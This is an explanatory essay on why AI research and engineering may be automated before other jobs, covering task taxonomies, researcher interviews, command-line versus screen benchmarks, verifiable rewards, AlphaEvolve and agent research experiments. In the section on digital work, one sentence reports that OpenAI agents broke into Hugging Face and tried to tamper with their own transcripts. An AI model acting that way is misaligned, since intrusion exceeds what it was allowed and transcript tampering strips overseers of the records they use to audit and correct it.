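# Why AI research and engineering might be automated before most other work

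## What is AI research made of, and what would it mean to automate it first?

AI research includes both the research and the engineering that people do to make and improve AI systems, from choosing ideas to maintaining the computers that train models. The few companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier labs. They already use their own models for a growing part of this work, and a number of researchers expect AI to automate AI research before most other jobs.

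The order of automation matters because AI research is the work that produces better AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a possible loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. (R&D stands for research and development.) They call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed. But if the loop did start early, every other occupation would face much more capable AI soon afterwards.

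### Models, agents and computing power

A language model is a program that continues a given text one short piece (a token) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which training adjusts, first so that the model predicts a very large body of text well, and later so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Computer code is text too, so the same model can write an essay or a program.

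An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, with little or no human input. Software runs each command the model writes and feeds the result back to it as text. A language model without tools can suggest how to fix a broken program, but an agent can open the files, change the code, run the program and try again if it crashes.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task. A person, another model or an automatic test scores each attempt, and training then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The method needs only a score, not a worked solution from a human, so it is easiest to use where attempts can be scored reliably and with little effort.

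AI research uses computing power, or compute, in two ways. Experiment compute trains and tests models to find out whether an idea works. Inference compute runs existing models, in this case agents that do research. A lab that replaces a researcher with agents pays for inference compute and still needs experiment compute, since an agent's idea needs the same test as a person's. The two uses can compete for the same chips. Three of the eight AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) named compute as a practical obstacle, because if agents turned out to be expensive to run, labs might prefer to spend spare compute on experiments and larger models.

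### One improvement, from idea to adoption

Sparse attention is a typical project. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the tokens before it. The standard form compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention skips most of them, which saves compute but may reduce accuracy. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), a shorter account of the same interviews, Owen quotes a researcher who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention.

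Such a project starts when someone at the lab sees that long documents take too much compute to process, and decides to spend the next two months on sparse attention rather than the other ideas on the list. The team then works out which comparisons to skip, how large a model to test on, and how much accuracy the lab would give up to save compute. Next it writes the code, including low-level routines for the chips, and a test of whether the model can still find a single fact in a long document. The first version rarely works. One of Owen's interviewees expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method.

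Next the team trains two small models that differ only in their attention. Somebody has to watch the runs, because chips fail and training can go wrong halfway. Then the team has to decide what the results mean. If the sparse model does worse, the idea may be bad, the code may contain an error that doesn't cause a crash, or the result may not hold for a large model. One researcher pointed out to Owen that when an agent reports that a method failed, it's also possible that the method is fine and the agent made a mistake.

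If the results are good, the team writes them up and argues for them, and the people who plan the lab's next large training run decide whether to include the change. An error at this point is serious because a large training run can take three months or more.

Real projects repeat these steps and take them out of order. Owen describes how a bug partway through sets off its own small round of guesses, experiments and analysis. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and that a failure at any one can hold up the whole loop. So a lab that automates most of the steps may still be limited by the speed of the rest.

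### Sixty tasks and a scale

Economists who study automation usually use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations in the United States, to break jobs into tasks. It is too coarse for AI research. The nearest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which would cover the entire sparse attention project. Existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are also insufficient for measuring how far the automation of AI research has come, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

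Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list, with more than sixty tasks in six phases. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI, which has used the list to classify the work of its own coding agents, summarises the phases like this:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
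- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and other people's work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

The sparse attention project goes through all six phases, beginning and ending with a decision. Within each phase, Epoch AI splits a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. It splits tasks most finely where they require research taste, the ability to judge which questions and ideas are worth pursuing before the results are in.

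The list is broad. "Run" includes keeping the service stable for a finished model's users, which many ordinary software companies also do for their own products. The more of this engineering one counts as AI research, the more a claim about AI research becomes a claim about software work in general. The scope is narrower on hardware, since Owen leaves chip design out of his definition and Chan and colleagues concentrate on advances in software.

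Epoch AI's authors also rate each task by how far current AI automates it.

| Level | Name | What AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional help with look-ups, brainstorming or polishing; the work itself does not change |
| 2 | Assists | Real speed-ups on parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Large chunks of the task under close human direction; a human makes the calls and joins the pieces |
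| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are the authors' judgement, and they call them quite subjective. They published the list as a first attempt, in a newsletter that Epoch AI says carries its authors' views and not necessarily those of the organisation. A deeper problem is that the tasks describe how people do AI research today, and future systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like it. Agents may not need a memo summarising the key findings, for example, if they can pass information to each other in some other way. A task could then stay at level 2 for ever without slowing research.

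### What researchers expected in 2024

The tasks will be automated at different times, and Owen's interviews are an early attempt to find out which would be first. He spoke for an hour with each of the eight researchers. Four had helped develop either large language models at frontier labs or leading open-source models. The others worked on topics such as model architecture and the inner workings of models.

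They disagreed about the pace. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. Four expected AI assistants to improve steadily but take over few tasks entirely. The other two expected only modest help, mostly with routine programming.

All eight researchers expected AI to take over implementation (coding and debugging) before it could create hypotheses or analyse results. Owen puts writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs among the easier tasks, and high-level planning and interpreting results among the harder ones. Opinions were divided on detailed planning, performance tuning and organising very large runs, which fall in between. One reason for this order is that a person can quickly check whether a bug is gone, so even an unreliable assistant is useful. A research direction can't be checked that way,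 and it calls for ideas far from anything in a model's training data. Some engineering has a similar problem with training data. One researcher said that much of his work was handling trouble in large computing clusters, which research papers seldom describe.

Six of the eight researchers Owen interviewed stressed how much depends on planning and hypotheses, but they described spending little time on these and a lot on engineering and debugging. AI could therefore do the work that takes up most of a researcher's hours while the researcher still makes the choices that direct the project. When Owen asked what would happen if AI could do tasks like the sparse attention experiment, one researcher answered that it would automate 60% of his time. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project of several months.

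Eight people are too few for a forecast, and the middle view on the pace of automation already looks too cautious. Chan and colleagues report that by September 2026, some research staff at leading AI companies delegated all their coding to AI. The predicted order of automation has held up better. OpenAI found that high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what its researchers' coding agents wrote between January and August 2026. However, planning takes few words, so a count of text probably understates it.

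### Three meanings of "first"

The claim that AI research will be "automated first" can mean that AI will be able to do this work before it can do other work, or that AI will do this work first in daily use. It can also mean full automation, where AI does every task of the job and no human has to direct, check or repair the result. Benchmarks give evidence of what AI could do, while Epoch AI's scale describes what it does in daily use, and only the top level of that scale comes near full automation.

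Anthropic has rated its own research on a scale of AI involvement. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of this work by August 2026. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, which would require a system to identify a problem, determine what needs doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person.

Which job is automated first can depend on what "automated" means. Compare a person who sorts routine chest X-rays into normal and abnormal all day with a research engineer at a frontier AI lab, using invented dates but ordinary steps. Suppose AI can match the X-ray sorter in 2027 and the engineer in 2028. X-ray sorting is then the first job AI is able to do. The lab gives the engineer's tasks to its new model within weeks, but the hospital doesn't use its system until 2031 because it needs a regulator's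 approval, a connection to its records and an agreement on who is liable for a missed tumour. Measured by use, AI research is automated about three years earlier. By 2033 the hospital has a long record of the system's errors on one narrow task and lets it work alone, while the lab keeps a person to decide what deserves a large training run until 2035. X-ray sorting is therefore the first job AI does without a person.

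Some apparent disagreements among experts come from the difference between automating a whole job and automating most of its daily work. Owen cites a large survey in which AI researchers' predictions for when their own job would be automated ranged from years to centuries away, but they agreed more closely that it was among the harder occupations to automate fully. That judgement covers every task in the job, so it is compatible with the view that AI will do most of the daily work in AI research sooner than in most other fields.

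### The reasons, and how to check them

Chan and colleagues are more than twenty researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In a single sentence, they argue that AI research "may well" be automated before most other work, for four reasons: it is primarily digital, it has many clear measures of success, automating it would bring a major competitive edge in the AI industry, and AI companies have data on their own workflows, and expertise in them, that nobody else can match.

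There are two more reasons. The first is low adoption friction, meaning little delay from law, liability, habit, integration, checking or security before people can use a capable system. Chan and colleagues note elsewhere that a lab can put an improved model to work on its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. The second is that frontier labs pay their researchers very well, so replacing an hour of their work is worth more than replacing an hour of most people's.

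Of the six reasons, digital work, clear measures and inside knowledge make it more likely that AI could do AI research early. Low friction shortens the time between AI becoming able to do the work and companies using it for that work. Competition and pay give the companies a motive to try. None of the six is a direct reason to think that a lab could soon do without people altogether.

Because the claim is about order, each reason has to pass three checks:

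1. It is true of AI research.
2. It is less true of the other work that AI might automate.
3. It covers the whole job, or a part that the argument names.

The second check is the easiest to forget. AI research is digital, which may explain why it would be automated before nursing, but cannot explain why it would be automated before bookkeeping or translation, which are also digital. The third check matters most for the measures of success. In the sparse attention project, the lab can time the new code and see at once whether it is faster, but it may not find out until a large model has finished training whether sparse attention was the right idea to work on for two months.

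## How much does it matter that the work is done on a computer?

An AI system can do digital work without a body, because it can edit a file or start a training run with the same commands a researcher would type. An AI system that changes bandages or repairs pipes needs a robot, and somebody has to build, pay for and maintain each one.

Digital workers are also easy to copy. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a lab that wants another agent loads the file onto more chips, whereas another human researcher needs years of training. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while frontier companies now employ thousands. Hyperdimensional's essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* adds that such a workforce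 would not sleep. This helps because training runs finish or crash at any hour. An agent can read the result at three in the morning and start the next run, so the chips don't sit idle until someone arrives.

Software can also log every command an agent gives and every reply it receives. If an experiment fails, a person or another model can find the step that went wrong, restore the files and try again from there. But the log needs to be protected from the agents. Chan and colleagues mention that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

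### One experiment in a cluster and one in a wet lab

Two small experiments illustrate the difference from physical research. In one, an AI lab tests a version of sparse attention on small models. In the other, a biology lab tests whether lacking a certain gene makes cancer cells more sensitive to a drug. Biologists call this wet-lab work because it involves liquids and living material. The durations are rough figures for ordinary practice, and both kinds of experiment vary a lot.

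| Step | Sparse attention | Cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | An agent writes the code: minutes to hours | A researcher designs the molecules that will cut the gene, orders them and waits for delivery: about a week |
| Make the test object | The cluster trains two small models side by side: hours to days | A researcher edits the cells, separates them and grows each into a colony: three to six weeks |
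| Check it | Automatic tests look for errors in the code: minutes | A researcher confirms that the gene no longer works: about a week |
| Measure | Both models take the same test: minutes to an hour | A researcher adds the drug and counts the surviving cells: under a week |
| Repeat | The cluster trains further copies at the same time: no extra days if chips are free | A researcher starts again with fresh cultures: two to three weeks |
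| Total | A day to a week | Two to three months |

A robot could do some of the work in the right-hand column, and many biology labs already use machines to move liquids. But the robot would still have to wait for the cells, which typically divide about once a day. Automating wet-lab work therefore requires machines that can handle physical materials, and even then much of the work can't go faster than the living material allows. An AI system would also get fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. Chan and colleagues expect that agents in AI research can test changes rapidly, while advances in biology might depend more on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

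The contrast applies to small AI experiments. A large training run can take as long as the whole experiment with the cells.

### How many other jobs are digital

In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated, in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, that people could do 37% of jobs in the United States entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. They used surveys of workers in the O\*NET database to rule out occupations if, for example, workers had to be outdoors every day or operating vehicles or machinery was very important. They then counted the workers in the remaining occupations.

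The estimate is only a rough guide to digital work, because it includes most teaching jobs, which people can do by video but which consist largely of dealing with pupils. Still, it suggests that tens of millions of American jobs could also be automated without robots.

For *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had a language model classify almost 18,000 O\*NET tasks, and it judged that 43.9% of them need a physical body. Most jobs mix physical and digital tasks, so this doesn't mean that the other 56% of jobs can be done entirely on a computer. A nurse's record-keeping is digital, for example, but software that keeps records can't replace the nurse. Tomei and Klein Teeselink also scored how well AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning, and computer occupations scored only slightly higher than office work.

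Many other jobs are also done on a computer, so that alone doesn't set AI research apart. An AI company could copy an agent that does payroll as easily as one that does research. If AI research is easier to automate than other desk work, it must be because of how people in AI research use their computers.

### Screens and command lines

Most office software has a graphical interface, with menus and buttons. To use it, an agent typically receives a picture of the screen, works out where the right button is, gives the coordinates for a click and waits for the next picture. At a command line, the agent types an instruction and gets text back. One line can rename a thousand files, and if something goes wrong, the fault is often identified in the error message. Language models learned from text, including a lot of code, so commands suit them better than mouse clicks.

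The headline results seem to contradict this. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 desktop tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and has to notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes the claim. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line tasks in areas such as software, machine learning and security. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 but only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to the company's announcement of the model (*GPT-6 Astra*).

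But the 72.6% is a partial score, and a Terminal-Bench task counts only if the agent solves it. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar software, defines the two ways of scoring OSWorld 2.0. Suppose an agent attempts N tasks and earns a share sᵢ of the points on task i, between 0 and 1. Then

- partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N
- full-completion score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

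An agent's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes, because each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. If an agent passed each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints 95% of the time, independently of the others, its partial score would average 95%, but it would complete only about a quarter of its tasks.

The website Steel.dev collects published OSWorld 2.0 results. The table sets some of them beside the Terminal-Bench scores in OpenAI's announcement.

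| Model | OSWorld 2.0, partial | OSWorld 2.0, full completion | Terminal-Bench 4.0, full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | 37.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% (offline tasks only) | none listed | 57.9% |

When only fully completed tasks count, Claude Opus 5 scores 21 percentage points higher on command-line tasks than on desktop tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 10 points higher. The gap between the leading scores is wider, at about 35 points. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has the best full-completion result on OSWorld 2.0, at 32.0%, according to Steel.dev. Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached 67.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by late November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*.

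Some OSWorld 2.0 scores can't be compared with each other because the tasks or grading differed. OpenAI used only the 82 tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic reported 41.7% full completion for Claude Fable 5.1, using tasks and grading it had modified. The benchmark's developers also changed tasks and grading between the June and August releases.

The two benchmarks also have different tasks, and their developers choose how hard to make them, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure the effect of the interface. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, although both versions use a command line. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed tasks that all the latest models solved every time and allowed agents eight hours for each task. On older, easier tests, the order is reversed, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified,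 an earlier set of short desktop tasks, and 78.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

*OSWorld 2.0* also attributes most failures to agents forgetting instructions, missing messages that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked the user, and not checking their work, rather than to trouble with clicking. GPT-5.5 relied little on the screen, spending 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs. An agent that forgets instructions would have trouble with a long research project too.

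### The same tasks through both interfaces

Experiments that give screen-based and command-based agents the same tasks are better evidence, and their results are mixed. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, with the same goals, starting points and final checks. The best screen-based agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-based agent completed 48.2%.

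However, the command-line agents could change their results only through a prepared set of commands for each program, and the rules barred them from editing the files with their own code. The prepared commands were enough to satisfy 37.6% of the checks. When the researchers added missing commands, success rose to 69.3%. They treat this figure as an upper limit because they used the checks to find out which commands were missing.

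*OpenComputer* (2026) found a similar trade-off on 343 tasks. Agents succeeded more often with the screen but worked much faster with the command line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 141 seconds per task with commands and 622 with the screen. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), every command-line agent beat every screen-based agent on 45 phone tasks, in about half as many steps. The gap was widest when the agent had to combine or filter many items. The researchers had picked the tasks to suit commands, so the result is weak evidence about phone use in general. Agents can also use both interfaces. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), the paper's own agent completed 41 more of 244 desktop tasks when it had a command line as well as the screen.

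The command line therefore helps most when the software lets a user do everything the task requires through text. In much office work, someone would first have to build the text commands, but AI researchers already write models and training settings as text files, start runs with commands and read the results in logs. An agent can write whatever code is missing. Hyperdimensional argues that a great deal of AI research is essentially software engineering.

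Text interfaces make AI research and engineering easier to automate than desk work that depends on closed graphical programs. But ordinary programmers, database administrators and many data analysts also work through text interfaces. The advantage over other desk work may not last either, because software companies can add text interfaces to their products and models are getting better at using screens.

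### Chips, clusters and three-month runs

AI research depends on some physical work. Construction workers build the data centres, factories make the chips, and technicians install cables and replace broken parts. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a training run on about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and attributes about 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. But only three of the stops needed significant manual work, because software handled the rest.

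Most of the physical work that AI research depends on belongs to other occupations. A research engineer working from a keyboard may notice that a chip is failing, move the training run to another machine and ask for a repair, but a technician replaces the chip. An AI system could therefore take over the engineer's job while people still did the technician's. If "AI research" included everything needed to supply and maintain the hardware, full automation would also require robots.

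Slow hardware and long training runs limit the pace of progress more than they limit how much of the work agents can automate. Suppose a project takes eight weeks of human work followed by a twelve-week training run. If agents do all the human work in one week, they have fully automated the researchers' part, but the project only shrinks from twenty weeks to thirteen. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would hold back progress. Labs might avoid some of them by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one, or by finding methods that need less training, but nobody knows how much time this could save.

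These limits could also keep people in the job. Chips are scarce, so a lab may not have enough to run all the agents it would like, and would then continue to employ people. And if a large run takes three months, a lab can observe only a few a year, which makes it hard to learn whether an agent's decisions about them are good. A cautious lab would probably keep a person in charge of those decisions for longer than it kept people writing code.

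The fact that AI research is done on a computer is a reason to expect it to be automated before plumbing or laboratory biology. It is a reason to expect AI research to be automated before other desk jobs only where those jobs depend on software that agents can't easily control through text.

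## How do machine learning experiments produce a signal that AI can learn from?

A small training run writes a set of numbers to a log file. An agent can read them, compare them with those from the previous run, and decide what to change without asking a person whether the result was good. This is largely what Chan and colleagues mean when they say AI research has clear measures of success.

Such measures also affect how models improve. Chan and colleagues warn that internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which requires a score for every attempt.

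### What a computer can measure

Experiments on language models mostly use four kinds of measure:

- loss on held-out data: how badly the model predicts text that the researchers kept out of its training
- benchmark accuracy: the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly
- training time to a fixed score: how long a training program takes to produce a model of a given quality
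- speed and memory: how fast the code runs and how much of the chip's memory it needs

To calculate the loss, the computer goes through the held-out text one token at a time. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the computer looks up the probability p of the token that really comes next. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N) / N

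A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit on that token, and a model that gives it 1/8 has a loss of three bits, so a lower loss is better. The loss has to be measured on text the model wasn't trained on, because otherwise the model could get a low loss by memorising the text.

The team that tests sparse attention would use several of these measures. The loss and a benchmark of long documents show how much quality the lab would give up, and the timings and memory figures show what it would save. Once the team has chosen the measures, a computer can apply them to every version in the same way.

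Measurements of loss and speed also show small improvements. An agent can tell a change that makes code 1% faster from one that makes it 2% faster, so it can combine many small gains into a large one. Few desk jobs have a similar measure. For instance, no program can calculate how good a contract is, and a badly drafted clause may cause no trouble until the two sides have a dispute years later.

### Searching for a better program

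An agent can use scores to search for a better program without changing its own language model. It proposes a change to a program, the computer runs and scores the changed version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next proposals.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that gives any candidate program one or more numerical scores. Language models then suggest edits, and the function scores each edited program. A database stores the programs with their scores, and the system includes some of them in the models' next prompt. The system runs easy tests first so that it can drop faulty programs before they use much computing power.

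The language models can be wrong most of the time, because a bad suggestion only gets a low score. But testing each suggestion takes computing time. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, needed millions of suggestions, so each test had to take no more than 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. AlphaEvolve uses more capable models and needs only thousands, which makes it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours testing a single suggestion, enough to train a small model as part of the test.

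Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve also made one of Gemini's kernels, the low-level routines that run on the chips, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This kernel therefore accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. Optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks, and now takes days of automated experiments. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

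People still had to decide what the scoring function should reward. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes how they spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions. They often noticed that a constraint was missing only after seeing early results.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a much smaller system called autoresearch in 2026. One file contains a complete language model and its training program, and an agent may change anything in it. A person writes the agent's instructions in a second file. Each training run lasts five minutes on a single chip, so the agent cannot get a better score by training for longer. The score is the loss on held-out text, measured in bits per byte rather than per token so that models that split text differently can be compared.

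If each run takes five minutes, the agent can try nearly 100 changes in an eight-hour night. Karpathy reported that about two days of runs produced roughly 20 changes that lowered the loss of a small model. When he applied them all to a larger model, the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The gain is modest, and the code was small enough to fit in one file, but the changes carried over to a model the agent had not worked on.

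### Training a model on its own attempts

Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the model itself. Researchers call the score a verifiable reward if a program computes it, for example by running tests on code the model wrote.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one programming task. An attempt scores 1 if the code passes every test and 0 if it doesn't, and two of the eight pass. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each score with the average of the group and divides the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread:

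- mean = 2/8 = 0.25
- standard deviation = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433
- value of a pass = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- value of a failure = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then changes the model's numbers slightly to make the tokens in the two passing attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely. How much each attempt changes them depends on the values above. A pass counts three times as much as a failure here because passes were rarer. If six attempts had passed, each pass would have a value of +0.58 and each failure −1.73.

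The method gives every token in a passing attempt the same credit, even tokens that contributed nothing, so training requires many attempts at many tasks to separate the useful habits from the rest.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, all the differences are zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight pass. For a model that solves a task with probability p, the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure in eight independent attempts is

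1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

When a model is trained by comparing eight attempts at a task, each marked as a success or a failure, it learns from the comparison only if the attempts include both. The chance of this is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, 90% for one it solves a quarter of the time, and less than 8% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. Developers therefore look for tasks of middling difficulty, and they have to find harder ones as the model improves.

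With partial scores, a model can learn from a task even when all its attempts fail. Suppose the eight programs pass 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the ten tests. If the score is the share of tests passed, the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.13. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, the best program gets +1.89 and the two that passed no tests get −1.13.

Machine learning experiments measure partial progress without extra work. An agent that fails to halve a model's training time may still have cut it by 4%, and timing the run is enough to show this. In many other jobs, somebody would have to decide how much credit a half-right answer deserves.

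### What one signal costs

Search and reinforcement learning both need many scores, so they are practical only where each score is cheap and arrives quickly. The table compares four kinds of signal, using assumed round prices of $0.05 an hour for one core of an ordinary processor, $3 an hour for an AI chip, and $40,000 for each patient in a clinical trial. A unit test automatically checks one small piece of code.

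| Signal | Assumed size | Delay | Cost | How many in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | One core | 10 seconds | About a hundredth of a cent | About 3 million a year |
| Small training run | One AI chip | 5 minutes | $0.25 | About 105,000 a year |
| Frontier training run | 100,000 AI chips | 90 days | About $650 million | Four a year |
| Clinical trial | 1,000 patients | 3 years | $40 million | One every three years |

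Consider a step of reinforcement learning that uses 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, so 512 scores. With unit tests, the scoring costs about seven cents. With five-minute training runs it costs $128, and a thousand such steps would cost $128,000, which a frontier lab can easily afford. If every score needed a frontier training run, a single step would cost more than $300 billion. (These amounts leave out the compute that the model uses to write its attempts.)

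The frontier run in the table is faster than the clinical trial but costs about 16 times as much, so AI research has no cheap signal for its largest decisions. Its advantage over medicine is in its small experiments, and depends on how well results from small models predict results in large ones. Chan and colleagues find the evidence unclear. Cheap experiments may be a poor guide to what works at frontier scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. Drug developers also have cheap early tests, on cells and animals, yet most drugs that reach trials in people still fail.

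### People and agents with the same score

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, made an early comparison between AI agents and human experts at research engineering. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) includes 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at seven tasks, such as making a kernel faster or fine-tuning a small language model to answer questions. Each person or agent got a working but poor solution, one to six AI chips, and a way to score their progress.

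With a total of two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents, built on models from 2024, submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people. Most of these solutions scored close to zero, but a few were very good. On the kernel task, two models beat all nine experts who tried it. Wijk and colleagues caution that real research engineering has a larger scope, less clear objectives and slower feedback.

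Scores on tasks of this kind have risen a lot since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company repeats with every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

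Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparing the models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. For code that a company already uses at scale, AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up of one kernel is probably a better guide to the remaining gains.

Anthropic has also let agents both choose the method and write the code. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) describes an April 2026 experiment in which agents worked on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. Methods were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance (0%) and that of a strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in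 800 hours of combined working time, which cost about $18,000. But Anthropic says that the result didn't transfer cleanly to its production models, and that people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read what the others had tried, propose a training method and write the code, then train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark b,

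closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect one. The total is the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of only 0.40. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its total is zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

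The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, which is some evidence that the method changed the models' behaviour and not only their scores. When the agents worked with only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

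For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic summarises the deception result as agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%.

Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test it and revise it based on its score, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each problem and built on the ones that worked. The agents' figure is also too favourable because it is the highest of many scores, each partly due to luck. The experiment shows how much a fast signal helps someone who can use it, but a fair comparison would have given the researchers the same signal. Frontier-lab researchers with more time and resources might also have had better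 ideas.

A second finding is less affected by this problem. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and another 30 without one, and the agents did about equally well in both sets. Once people had chosen the problem and built the benchmarks, the agents didn't seem to need human suggestions about where to start.

The agents did well in a setting where each test took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after a model has been working for days, because measuring them would take many long runs.

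A score and a lot of compute are not always enough. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Owen and Bye gave 3,000 chip-hours each to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training technique. They compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Newer models that probably knew the paper from their training data still fell short of its result, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty. The study covers a single paper. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

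These experiments suggest that agents are strongest when they can make many attempts that each take little time or compute, improving the result a little each time, and weaker when progress depends on a new method that may bring no gain until every part works.

### Which parts of AI research have a score

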